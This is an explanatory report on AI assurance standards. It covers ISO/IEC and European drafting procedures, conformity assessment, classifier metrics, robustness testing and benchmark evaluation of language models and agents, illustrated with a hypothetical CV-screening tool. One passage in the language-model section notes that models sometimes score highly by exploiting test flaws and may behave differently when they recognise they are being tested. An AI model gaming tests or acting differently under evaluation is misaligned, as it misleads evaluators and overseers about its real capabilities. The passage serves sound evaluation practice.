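# Technical standards for AI assurance

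## What AI standards are and how assurance uses them

A technical standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out, by consensus, rules, guidelines or characteristics for repeated use. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publish jointly on information technology, give roughly this definition in their drafting rules (ISO/IEC, 2021). One familiar standard sets the proportions of A4 paper. Artificial intelligence (AI) standards cover less tangible things, such as how to calculate a system's error rate or how a company should track the risks its software creates.

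AI standards are mainly used in assurance, a term from accountancy that means producing evidence and checks that give other people grounds to trust a claim about a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) describes assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating, and argues that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". An auditor who uses a private method can offer an opinion, but nobody else can repeat the check or compare it with another auditor's.

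Suppose a company builds a tool that reads CVs and recommends applicants for interview, and sells it to employers in several countries. In AI regulation, the company is the provider and each employer is a deployer. The provider advertises the tool as accurate, fair and secure. An employer about to buy the tool, an applicant who got no interview and a labour regulator all have reasons to want evidence for these claims.

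### Types of document, and "shall" against "should"

The letters in front of a document's number show its status. An International Standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation, has been through the full drafting procedure. A Technical Specification (TS), such as ISO/IEC TS 12791 on treating unwanted bias in machine learning, has not completed all of it. ISO and IEC publish a Technical Specification when the subject is still developing or when there are not enough votes for a full standard. It may contain requirements, and it may compete with another Technical Specification on the same subject, as long as neither conflicts with an existing International Standard.

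A Technical Report (TR) contains only information, such as a survey or an account of the state of the art. Under ISO/IEC's rules, it may not include requirements, recommendations or permissions. An auditor therefore could not check a provider's claim of "compliance" with ISO/IEC TR 24027, a report on bias in AI systems.

"Code of practice" is a looser term. ISO treats a code of practice as one form of International Standard, but governments also use the name for their own documents. For example, the European Commission has endorsed a voluntary code to help developers of general-purpose models comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI. Following that code does not bring the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request to support an EU law) can bring. Readers therefore need to check who issued a code of practice and what legal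 effect, if any, it has.

In a standard, the verb determines how binding each sentence is. "Shall" marks a requirement, which anyone claiming conformity has to meet without deviation. "Should" marks a recommendation, "may" gives permission, and "can" states a possibility. ISO and IEC keep "must" for constraints that come from outside the document, such as national conditions or laws of nature. Their example of a law of nature is that all fish must maintain a balance of salt and water. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that European drafters also use "shall", "should", "may" and "can" in these ways.

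If a standard contains the sentence "the provider shall record the recommendation rate for each group of applicants", an auditor can fail a provider who has no such record. If the sentence used "should" instead of "shall", the auditor could only note that the record is missing. ISO and IEC also insist that requirements be objectively verifiable, and they bar phrases like "sufficiently strong". By the same rule, "the tool shall be sufficiently fair" could not be a requirement, because it doesn't specify what to measure.

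The requirements in a standard, even those worded with "shall", are not binding by themselves. ISO and IEC state that an obligation to follow a standard arises when a law or a contract refers to it.

### Measurement standards and process standards

A measurement standard explains how to obtain a number about a system. ISO/IEC 4213, for example, covers performance measurement for AI systems that classify, predict quantities, group data or make recommendations. It was still in draft in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards authorities. A test of the CV tool might use 1,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have already sorted. If the tool disagrees with the recruiters on 80 of them, its error rate is 8%. The standard defines what counts as an error and how to report the figure, but it doesn't establish whether 8%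 is good enough or whether the recruiters were right.

A process standard sets out steps for an organisation to take but does not specify the results. The one that comes up most often in AI assurance is ISO/IEC 42001, which covers an organisation's management system, meaning the policies, roles, records and reviews it uses to control its AI work. A provider might satisfy such a standard by putting someone in charge of bias, scheduling reviews and keeping minutes, whether the tool it sells has an error rate of 8% or 20%.

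The AI Standards Hub, a British initiative that helps people find and influence AI standards, also lists terminology standards, interface standards and performance requirements in its *Standards at a glance*. Performance requirements set a threshold, such as the accuracy a medical device needs before a hospital can use it safely.

ISO and IEC tell drafters to specify performance wherever possible, so their standards would normally consist mostly of tests and thresholds. A standard for tables, for example, should set out how stable and strong a table must be, and let the maker choose something other than four wooden legs. Drafters should usually prefer tests on the finished product to rules about the manufacturing process. Yet much of the work on AI concerns process, and Bisconti and Galisai offer a fair explanation. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, and a small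 change in the data can cause a large drop in performance. Providers also update models after sale, so the results of a test at launch become outdated.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that a general AI standard has to serve every sector, though a miss rate that is tolerable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose that general standards specify methods and forms of evidence, and that separate "profiles" set the thresholds for each sector. No profile for hiring appears among the main titles that Portail Qualité listed for the international and European AI committees in July 2026.

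ISO and IEC allow exceptions to their preference for product tests. They accept that performance testing can become long and costly, and that some goods, such as pressure vessels, require inspection of the manufacturing process. AI may be more like a pressure vessel than a table, but that would be a reason to inspect the process in addition to testing the product, not instead of testing it.

### Who writes them

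The international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, a subcommittee of the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. Its members are national standards bodies. It developed ISO/IEC 42001 and also advises other ISO and IEC committees that deal with products containing AI.

JTC 21 is the main committee drafting AI standards in Europe. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three standards organisations the EU recognises, set it up in June 2021. It adopts international standards where they suit European law and otherwise writes its own. For example, the European Commission judged that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 did not match the quality management system the AI Act requires, and asked for a separate European standard. ETSI, the third recognised organisation, began in telecommunications, and its most relevant work for AI assurance is on the security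 of AI systems.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce. Much of what it publishes on AI is voluntary guidance and test methods rather than standards that national bodies vote on. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association whose standards include IEEE 7003, on algorithmic bias. The International Telecommunication Union's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) calls IEEE "practitioner-driven".

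### From draft to standard

An ISO or IEC standard begins as a proposal, usually from a national body. Under the ISO/IEC (2026) rules, two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must accept the proposal, and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, must nominate experts to write a working draft. A committee draft normally follows, and national bodies have at least eight weeks to comment on it.

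The next stage is the enquiry, a 12-week vote open to all national bodies. According to ISO, members circulate the text in their own countries for comment and base their national vote on the comments. An employers' federation or a trade union can most easily comment at this stage. If the draft passes but needs technical changes, a final draft usually goes out for a six-week vote, after which nobody may change its technical content. Publication follows within six weeks. ISO and IEC cancel a project that has not reached the final vote after 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once by up to a year.

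At each vote, a draft passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons are not counted. Suppose 30 participating members vote, 20 for and 10 against. That satisfies the two-thirds rule, but if nobody else votes, a third of the total is negative and the draft fails. If ten more countries that took no part in the drafting vote in favour, the negative share falls to exactly a quarter and the draft passes.

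"Consensus" in this setting means general agreement without sustained opposition from an important part of the interests concerned, so it does not require unanimity. The committee's leadership decides whether an objection amounts to such opposition. If it does, the leadership must try in good faith to resolve it, but need not succeed. Outside organisations, such as a group representing job applicants, can join as liaisons and comment, but cannot vote.

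Technical Specifications and Technical Reports go through a shorter process, with an eight-week ballot and no general enquiry. A specification needs approval from two-thirds of the participating members who vote, and a report needs a simple majority.

European standards that support the AI Act start with a request from the Commission, which identifies the legal provisions that need a standard. JTC 21 drafts the text and adds an annex that matches its clauses to those provisions. Independent consultants appointed by the Commission check the match. The draft then goes to the national bodies for enquiry and a formal vote. Finally, the Commission carries out its own review before giving the standard any legal effect.

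### Who checks, and what to call the check

Conformity assessment means showing that a product, process or organisation meets stated requirements. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the field's standard vocabulary, classifies it by who does the checking.

In first-party assessment, or self-assessment, the provider checks its own tool. An assessment by a consultant who acts for the provider and under its control is also first-party. In second-party assessment, the check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as an employer who runs the CV tool on last year's applications before buying it. ISO and IEC also include consumer organisations and regulators who enforce consumer protection law in this category. In third-party assessment, the assessor is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the tool. Applicants do not fit neatly into this scheme,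 because the tool judges them but employers use it.

People in AI often confuse the terms for different kinds of checks. Testing determines a characteristic by a set procedure, and the 8% error rate would be a test result. An audit gathers information and judges it against requirements fixed beforehand. Certification is a third party's statement, based on evidence such as tests and audits, that the requirements are met. When the provider makes the statement itself, it is called a declaration. Carnahan and Phelps (2018), in the NIST primer *ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, write that declarations generally suit cases where a failure would do little harm, or where penalties and recalls can deal with it.

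Accreditation is a third party's finding that a certification body or laboratory is competent, impartial and consistent in a particular kind of work. The accreditation body assesses the certifier but does not certify the CV tool.

AI practitioners use terms like "audit" loosely. For example, the UK government describes a "bias audit" as an assessment of a system's inputs and outputs to determine whether there is unfair bias. In ISO/IEC's terms, this is closer to a test if nobody has decided in advance how large a difference between groups counts as unfair.

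A buyer also needs to know what a certificate covers. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot whose cord meets an electrical safety standard, which is no evidence about the heating element. Similarly, a certificate for the provider's management system does not cover the CV tool.

### What people would ask about the CV tool

The UK government's guide matches the questions in a bias audit to types of standards. The table does the same for the whole tool. It marks documents still in preparation in July 2026 as drafts. The prefix "prEN" indicates a draft European standard.

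| Who asks | Question | Kind of standard | Relevant document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | How often does the tool pass over a good applicant or recommend a weak one? | Measurement | ISO/IEC 4213 (draft) |
| Buyer | Who at the provider answers for the tool when it changes after purchase? | Process | ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Buyer | Can an outsider tamper with the tool? | Cybersecurity specification | prEN 18282 (draft) |
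| Applicant | Does it recommend people like me less often? | Measurement | ISO/IEC TR 24027; prEN 18283 (draft) |
| Applicant | Why did it turn me down? | Guidance on explaining AI systems | ISO/IEC TS 6254 |
| Applicant | Can a person overrule it? | Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 (draft) |
| Regulator | Which risks did the provider look for, and what did it do about them? | Process | ISO/IEC 23894; prEN 18228 (draft) |
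| Regulator | Can we reconstruct a past recommendation? | Logging | ISO/IEC 24970 (draft); prEN 18229-1 (draft) |
| Regulator | How big a gap between groups is too big? | Performance requirement | No general figure |
| All three | What does the provider mean by "bias"? | Terminology | ISO/IEC TR 24027; IEEE 7003 |

The row on the size of the gap is the difficult one. The UK government's guide lists the question "Is some bias acceptable?" under product and performance requirements, with two documents beside it. The first, TR 24027, is a Technical Report and so cannot set requirements. The second, 12791, is a Technical Specification and could set them, but it covers classification and regression in general, so any threshold in it would face Bisconti and Galisai's objection that no single threshold makes sense across sectors. A regulator who wants a number will have to look for it in discrimination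 law, but an employer can write one into the purchase contract.

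## Performance tests for classifiers and other single-task systems

A classifier sorts items into classes. The CV tool uses two, recommended and not recommended. The main international document on testing such systems is ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), or TS 4213 for short. Testers who follow it decide which task to evaluate, choose the metrics, run the system on prepared data, collect its outputs and calculate the results. Many of its rules concern the data, because a test on the wrong data produces a precise but largely meaningless figure.

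### Stating the purpose and controlling the data

ISO/IEC distinguish tests that developers run while tuning a model from tests that estimate how well the finished model performs. An employer thinking of buying the CV tool needs the second kind. Testers may also want to compare several models or check whether a model already in use performs worse on newer data.

Three of the controls on data are "shall" requirements. Testers must use the same test data for every model they compare. The test data must not overlap with the training data, the examples the model learned from. Developers must not use any information from the test data to adjust the model's settings, since this usually makes the results too optimistic.

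TS 4213 recommends but does not require that test data represent the system's intended use. An auditor could therefore fail a provider that tested its tool on CVs from the training data, but not one that tested it on software engineers' CVs and sold it to hospitals for hiring nurses. The second mistake could easily be worse, but overlap between training and test data is much easier to check, and ISO and IEC want requirements to be objectively verifiable.

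Information can leak into a test even when no file appears twice. ISO/IEC's example is a model that distinguishes native from non-native Spanish speakers. If recordings of one person appear in both the training and the test data, the model can score well by recognising the voice. Putting each speaker in only one of the two sets prevents this. For the CV tool, that means keeping all of an applicant's CVs in the same set, since people apply for several jobs with nearly the same text.

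ISO/IEC also warn about "channel effects", which come from how people collected the data. If all the cat photos in a dataset are high-resolution and all the dog photos are low-resolution, a model can learn to sort by resolution. Similarly, if most of the successful CVs in the training data came through one recruitment agency, the CV tool might learn to recognise the agency's template.

Testers also need a "ground truth", meaning the answers they treat as correct. For the CV tool, this might be recruiters' judgements of who is qualified. ISO/IEC suggest measuring how far the people who label the data agree, for example with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Suppose two recruiters each judge 200 of 1,000 applicants to be qualified, and agree about 900 of the applicants. If each had picked 200 at random, they would have agreed about 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8).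 Kappa is (0.90 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A tool that matches one of these recruiters 90% of the time does about as well as the other recruiter. A much higher score might only mean that the tool has picked up one recruiter's habits.

When data are scarce, developers often use cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, train a model on nine of them, test it on the tenth, and repeat until they have tested on every part. ISO/IEC accept this as a way to compare designs. But developers usually retrain the model on all the data afterwards. A provider that reports only a cross-validation average has therefore not tested the model it sells, and the average gives only a rough idea of how that model will perform.

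### Computing the metrics

Suppose the provider tests the CV tool on 1,000 new applications. Recruiters judge 200 of the applicants to be qualified. The tool recommends 220 applicants, of whom 160 are qualified. A confusion matrix shows the four possible outcomes:

| | Recommended | Not recommended | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 160 true positives (TP) | 40 false negatives (FN) | 200 |
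| Not qualified | 60 false positives (FP) | 740 true negatives (TN) | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

The usual metrics are ratios of these counts. The last column of the next table gives the scores of a tool that rejects everyone.

| Metric | What it measures | Formula | CV tool | Rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are correct | (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN) | 90% | 80% |
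| Precision | Share of recommended applicants who are qualified | TP / (TP + FP) | 72.7% | Undefined |
| Recall | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool recommends | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 0% |
| Specificity | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool turns down | TN / (TN + FP) | 92.5% | 100% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 0.76 | 0 |

Rejecting everyone gives 80% accuracy, so the tool's 90% is less impressive than it sounds. ISO/IEC warn that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the other, and suggest that macro-averaged metrics, which give each class equal weight, are sometimes more appropriate. The macro-averaged recall is about 86% for the CV tool (the mean of 80% and 92.5%) and 50% for rejecting everyone. TS 4213 also has a clause on choosing baselines. For the CV tool, good baselines might include the employer's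 existing keyword filter and a human recruiter.

The F1 score treats precision and recall as equally important. A more general version, Fβ, lets testers change the balance:

Fβ = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

The tool scores 0.78 with β = 2, which favours recall, and 0.74 with β = 0.5, which favours precision. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*, point out that combined scores like these hide which kind of error a system makes. The effect of β is also not proportional, so an outsider would struggle to tell from an F-score how much the provider cared about missing good applicants. Reporting precision and recall separately avoids the problem.

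Many classifiers produce a score for each item, and someone chooses the cut-off. Suppose the employer lowers the cut-off until the tool recommends 300 applicants, 180 of them qualified. Recall rises to 90%, precision falls to 60% and accuracy falls to 86%. An employer with few good applicants might reasonably prefer this setting despite its lower accuracy. Testers can show the trade-off across all cut-offs with a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots recall against the false positive rate, or with a curve of precision against recall. ISO/IEC consider the precision-recall curve more suitable when the classes are unbalanced.

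### Testing for significance and reporting

A different sample of applicants would have given slightly different results. The usual approximate 95% interval for recall is

recall ± 1.96 × √(recall × (1 − recall) / number of qualified applicants)

With a recall of 0.8 and 200 qualified applicants, this gives about plus or minus 5.5 percentage points, or a range of 74.5% to 85.5%. Only qualified applicants count towards recall, so if the test has 1,000 CVs, the other 800 do not narrow the interval. Halving its width would take four times as many qualified applicants. The interval does not include error from poor labels or unrepresentative CVs, which may well be larger.

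Significance tests help show whether a difference between two models could be due to chance. TS 4213 includes the McNemar test, which suits two models run on the same cases. Suppose a new version of the CV tool corrects 40 of the old version's mistakes but makes 28 new ones, raising accuracy from 90% to 91.2%. The McNemar test uses only the 68 cases where one version was right and the other wrong, and its statistic is (40 − 28)² / 68, or about 2.1. That is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level, so the provider has no good evidence that the new version is better.

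If a provider tries 20 versions that are no better than the old one, and the comparisons are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significantly different at the 5% level. TS 4213 includes corrections for this. The simplest, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, so each version would have to differ significantly at the 0.25% level.

ISO/IEC recommend that the test report disclose the model's settings and any known channel effects in the training data. According to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the EU's AI Act goes further by requiring the provider of a high-risk system to list and justify its accuracy metrics and to state the expected accuracy both overall and for relevant groups of people.

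### Choosing tests by risk

TS 4213 helps testers measure classification well, but they also need to decide which other tests to run. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (TS 42119-2, November 2025) covers that decision. It applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series, an established set of standards for testing any kind of software, to AI systems. Testers choose tests that address the risks of the system and of its development and maintenance.

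The 29119 series provides test processes for the organisation, for managing testing and for running tests, along with templates for test documents and techniques for designing test cases. ISO/IEC add tests that ordinary software doesn't need, including tests of data quality and of the model. An annex in the final draft gives an example risk assessment.

For the CV tool, one risk might be that it misreads CVs with two columns. The provider could test for this by submitting the same CV in several layouts and comparing the recommendations. Another risk is that an update makes the tool worse, which the provider could check by rerunning the old tests after each update. This approach directs effort to where failures would matter most, but it would miss a problem such as two-column CVs if nobody at the provider had thought to list it as a risk.

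Other parts of the 42119 series cover verification and validation, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and generative systems that respond to text prompts.

### Testing robustness

A robust system keeps performing well when its inputs or conditions change. The ISO/IEC 24029 series addresses the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a Technical Report from 2021, is an overview. Part 2, from 2023, covers formal methods, and Part 3, still a draft in early 2026, covers statistical methods.

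With a formal method, testers try to prove that the output stays the same for every input within a defined range. Suppose a simple tool adds up weighted inputs and recommends anyone who scores at least 0.50. If the input for work experience has a weight of 0.3 and might be wrong by up to 0.1, the error can move the score by at most 0.03. An error of that size therefore can't change the recommendation for an applicant who scores 0.56. For a neural network, testers have to calculate such limits through many layers, and the limits often become too loose to prove anything, even when the network is stable.

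Statistical methods instead sample many altered inputs and count how often the output changes. If testers make 300 random alterations to a CV and the recommendation never changes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such alterations would change it. This works on networks too large for formal proof, but it isn't proof itself, and an applicant looking for a weakness would not choose alterations at random. The draft of ISO/IEC's *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* describes statistical methods as a way to explore a wide range of inputs, in combination with any other scheme for assessing robustness. National bodies had until 27 April 2026 to vote on the draft, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

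With either kind of method, testers have to decide which alterations matter. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspects of a system's performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which disturbances the system must withstand ("robustness to what"). Spelling mistakes and unusual layouts should probably have little effect on the CV tool's results, but removing a required qualification should change them. General standards for all sectors cannot easily make that distinction. The paper finds that the planned European standards lack this detail and proposes adding more specific layers to them.

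### The revision of TS 4213 and the European drafts

TS 4213 covers only classification. If the CV tool ranks applicants and a recruiter reads just the top 20, the order matters too, and the metrics above don't measure it. A full International Standard, *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks*, will replace TS 4213. ISO/IEC registered the draft for the enquiry stage on 29 May 2026, and the 2022 specification remains the published version until the new standard comes out.

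The European drafts on accuracy and robustness have been renumbered. In February 2026, according to ETUC, a single draft, prEN 18229-2, covered both subjects, and the working group was about to send it to the European Commission. The committee then divided the series into smaller parts. When CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* went out for enquiry in May as Part 1, it covered only logging. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from Germany's standards institute, lists accuracy as Part 4 and robustness as Part 5, both with a start date of 4 August 2026.

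| Subject | Part of prEN 18229 in February 2026 | Part by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | 1 | 1 |
| Transparency | 1 | 2 |
| Human oversight | 1 | 3 |
| Accuracy | 2 | 4 |
| Robustness | 2 | 5 |

Older documents can therefore send readers to the wrong draft. For example, a robustness guide from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisor, refers readers to prEN 18229-2, which is now the number of the draft on transparency.

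ISO/IEC 25059, which was under revision in July 2026, contains a quality model for AI systems, which is a list of characteristics for evaluators to consider. One of them is functional correctness, or how far a system gives the right results. This is close to what the AI Act means by accuracy. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that the Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its developers designed it for, and distinguishes it from the statistical metric of the same name. In spring 2026, national bodies voted on a new project, ISO/IEC 26582, that would use the quality model as a basis for conformity assessment of functional correctness. Assessors would want to know what score is enough.

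### Why there is no pass mark

None of these documents sets a general pass mark. The AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" but gives no figure. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the European standards to focus on procedure and let providers set the threshold, subject to later review by the authorities.

This makes statistical sense, because a fixed pass mark for precision or accuracy would mostly test what share of the applicants were qualified. Suppose another employer uses the same CV tool, with the same recall and specificity, but only 50 of its 1,000 applicants are qualified. The tool would recommend about 111 people, only 40 of them qualified, so its precision would fall from 73% to 36%. Its accuracy would rise to about 92%, but rejecting everyone would be 95% accurate.

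The right threshold also depends on what people use the system for. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues take the example of software that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. If it replaces a dermatologist's check-ups, it should perform better than dermatologists. If it only supplements visits to a general practitioner, a lower standard may be enough. They add that experts don't agree on acceptable error rates across fields, and that European standards bodies usually avoid hard questions of value. They conclude that uniform thresholds cannot work.

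The main counterargument is that, without a pass mark, providers largely judge themselves. A company could sell a poor tool, document its reasoning carefully and still claim to have followed the standard. A rejected applicant would gain little from that paperwork. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues accept that the AI Act's open wording leaves room for poor choices that cause harm. They also note that EU product law is supposed to be precise enough for authorities to assess compliance even where no standard exists. Some Chinese rules contain numeric pass marks for AI, which shows that they are possible in practice.

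The case against a single number for all AI systems seems convincing, but it doesn't rule out numbers for particular uses, such as the sector profiles that Bisconti and Galisai propose, or stricter general rules. A standard could require providers to beat a trivial baseline, to announce their threshold before the test, and to meet it at the lower end of the confidence interval. Under the last rule, a provider that had promised 75% recall for the CV tool would narrowly fail, because the interval begins at 74.5%.

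## Performance tests for language models and agents

Many providers now build their products on a large language model, a system that is trained on huge amounts of text and can respond to almost any written request. Suppose the CV tool's provider replaces its classifier with a language model. The new version still recommends applicants, but it also writes a paragraph about each one. A confusion matrix still works for the recommendations but not for the paragraphs, because there is more than one correct way to describe an applicant.

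Two good summaries of the same CV may have few words in common, so a program can't mark a summary by checking how closely its wording matches a reference answer. The best automatic tools for judging whether two texts mean the same thing are themselves language models, and they make mistakes too.

Scores also depend on the wording of the prompt and on the harness, the software that puts the questions to the model and marks its replies. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* reports that nominally identical evaluations can produce scores up to 20 percentage points apart. In one case, researchers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed conflicting scores for the same model on the same benchmark (a fixed set of test questions). After a long investigation, they concluded that the testers had used different harnesses.

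TS 4213 forbids overlap between training and test data, but that rule is hard to check for a model trained on much of the public internet. If a benchmark is public, its answers may be in the model's training data, a problem testers call contamination. Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning the best models all score too close to the top for the test to separate them. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, now lists several once-prominent benchmarks as "legacy", including GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. An ISO standard can take three years to write, so one that prescribed particular benchmarks might be out of date on publication. The main guidance therefore concerns testing methods.

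### Two guides to benchmark testing

NIST published a draft guide, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and announced it in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft's nine practices cover setting objectives and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The office that wrote it is now NIST's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

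The other guide, *Best Practice*, builds on the NIST draft. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science wrote it for third-party evaluators who use existing benchmarks. The Network brings together government institutes from nine countries and the EU, and completed the guide in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

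Both guides are voluntary, and AI 800-2 is probably still a draft. Comments closed on 31 March 2026, and the Network still linked to the draft in July. In early December, NIST's list of the centre's updates included no final version, though the list is incomplete.

Testers begin with the construct, which is the ability or property they want to measure. The Network wants them to define it precisely in advance and to say what it leaves out. "Understands CVs" is too vague. "Finds every qualification that the job advert requires, in CVs written in English" is better, and a buyer who reads it knows not to assume anything about CVs in French.

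A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. If the CV tool finds qualifications only when the CV repeats the advert's wording, a high score may reflect keyword matching. Testers could check for this by rewriting the CVs in different words. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), a proposal for applying ideas from psychological testing to AI, separates claims about a criterion from claims about a construct as the first step in deciding what evidence a test needs. Agreement with an employer's recruiters is a criterion that testers can observe directly, but "good judgement of applicants" is a construct, so the provider has to argue that the test captures it.

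The next step is to choose a benchmark. The Network recommends inspecting the questions by hand where possible and recording whether the benchmark measures the construct directly, measures something related or predicts a later outcome. Its difficulty should suit the models being tested. Keeping the questions private reduces the risk of contamination.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST considers automated benchmarks best for structured tasks with verifiable answers that don't change over time, and weaker where the task is subjective or people work alongside the system. Hiring is partly subjective, and a recruiter usually reads what the CV tool writes. A benchmark score could therefore screen out bad versions of the tool, but it would be weak evidence that the tool improves hiring.

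Testers then specify the protocol, which includes the prompts, the model's settings and the scoring rules. The Network says scoring should always be the same for every model, but prompts can differ. A prompt written for one model may work poorly for another, so a test of what each model can do should give each a prompt that works for it. An employer who will use the provider's standard prompt should test with that prompt.

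### Eliciting ability and checking the grader

Capability elicitation means adjusting prompts and settings until the model shows the ability that testers want to measure. It also creates a new way to overfit. If testers try 30 prompts and report the best score on the same questions, part of that score is luck. The Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests dividing the questions into three separate sets:

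| Set | Suggested size | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 2–5 questions | Trying things out by hand |
| Tuning | 70–80% of questions | Choosing prompts and settings |
| Evaluation | 20–30% of questions | Producing the final score |

On a benchmark of 500 questions, this leaves only 100 to 150 for the final score. A result of 80% would have a margin of error of roughly 6 to 8 points, compared with 3.5 for the full set. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that a large benchmark can use a smaller share for tuning. Even with 500 questions, a tester could reasonably tune on a much smaller share.

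When a language model grades the answers, the Network wants testers to compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample. Suppose a grader accepts 95% of good summaries but also 20% of bad ones. A model that writes good summaries 80% of the time would score 80% (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2), which happens to be correct. One that writes them 60% of the time would score 65%, so the grader would shrink a 20-point gap to 15. Testers who know the grader's error rates can correct for them.

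Testers also need to read some of the transcripts, because models sometimes score highly by finding the answers online or by exploiting flaws in the test. Models may also behave differently when something in the prompt suggests a test, and the Network warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. Two companies may serve the same model with different capabilities, so test results can depend on which company runs it.

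The Network does not cover the interpretation of results in its guide, though it asks for measures of uncertainty and full logs. NIST devotes a third of its draft's structure to analysis and reporting. Smith notes that NIST advises evaluators to qualify their claims and not to generalise beyond what the benchmark covers. For example, an evaluator would report "found 80% of required qualifications in 500 English-language nursing CVs" rather than "80% accurate". The EU's code for general-purpose models requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible.

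### Accuracy on these questions and on questions like them

A score of 80% on a 500-question benchmark can describe a model's accuracy on those questions or on all the similar questions that the benchmark could have included. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by NIST as AI 800-3, calls the first benchmark accuracy and the second generalised accuracy. An employer using a model to screen CVs usually cares about generalised accuracy, since its own applicants' CVs aren't in the benchmark.

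The usual formula gives a margin of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), or about 3.5 points. For generalised accuracy, this assumes that the questions are independent. Suppose instead that the benchmark consists of 100 CVs with five questions on each. A model that misreads a CV will probably get several of its questions wrong. If results on the same CV have a correlation of 0.5, the variance increases by a factor of

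1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3

The margin increases by √3, to about 6.1 points. The 500 questions then provide about as much information as 167 independent ones.

For benchmark accuracy, the questions are fixed, and the uncertainty comes from the model giving different answers to the same question. Let B be the variance between questions, W the variance within them, n the number of independent questions and k the number of runs. Then:

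- margin for benchmark accuracy = 1.96 × √(W / (n × k))
- margin for generalised accuracy = 1.96 × √(B / n + W / (n × k))

With a score of 80%, B and W add up to 0.16. If B is 0.12 and W is 0.04, the margins for 500 independent questions are:

| Runs per question | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±1.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 5 | ±0.8 points | ±3.1 points |
| 50 | ±0.2 points | ±3.0 points |

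Rerunning the test soon stops improving the estimate of generalised accuracy, and further improvement requires more questions. A provider could truthfully report a margin of error of 0.2 points and still mislead a buyer who took it to apply to new CVs. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

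Keller and colleagues propose estimating generalised accuracy with a generalised linear mixed model. In a simple version, the chance p of a correct answer depends on the model's ability a and the question's difficulty d:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a − d

A model with an ability of 1.5 has an 82% chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 38% chance of correctly answering one of difficulty 2. "Mixed" means the analysis treats the abilities as fixed and the difficulties as random draws from a wider population of questions. Fitting the results of many models together gives estimates of both abilities and difficulties.

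Keller and colleagues tried this method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It gave similar accuracy figures to simple averaging, with narrower margins of error. It also showed that the difficulty labels question writers had assigned in GPQA Diamond were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models. In another benchmark, a group of models averaged about 83% on each of two tasks, but their answers to the same question were more consistent on one task than on the other.

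This approach requires extra assumptions, for example about how difficulties are distributed. Testers can check some of them against the data. A buyer who can't follow the statistics would get most of the benefit if the provider disclosed which kind of accuracy it means and whether the questions come in groups.

### Agents and reliability

An agent is a system that uses tools, such as a web browser, and decides how to complete a task. As an agent, the CV tool might collect applications, rank them and send out invitations. A mistake would then reach applicants before a recruiter saw it, so consistency matters more.

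Two agents can both complete 80% of 100 tasks even if one always fails the same 20 tasks and the other has a 20% chance of failing any task on any attempt.

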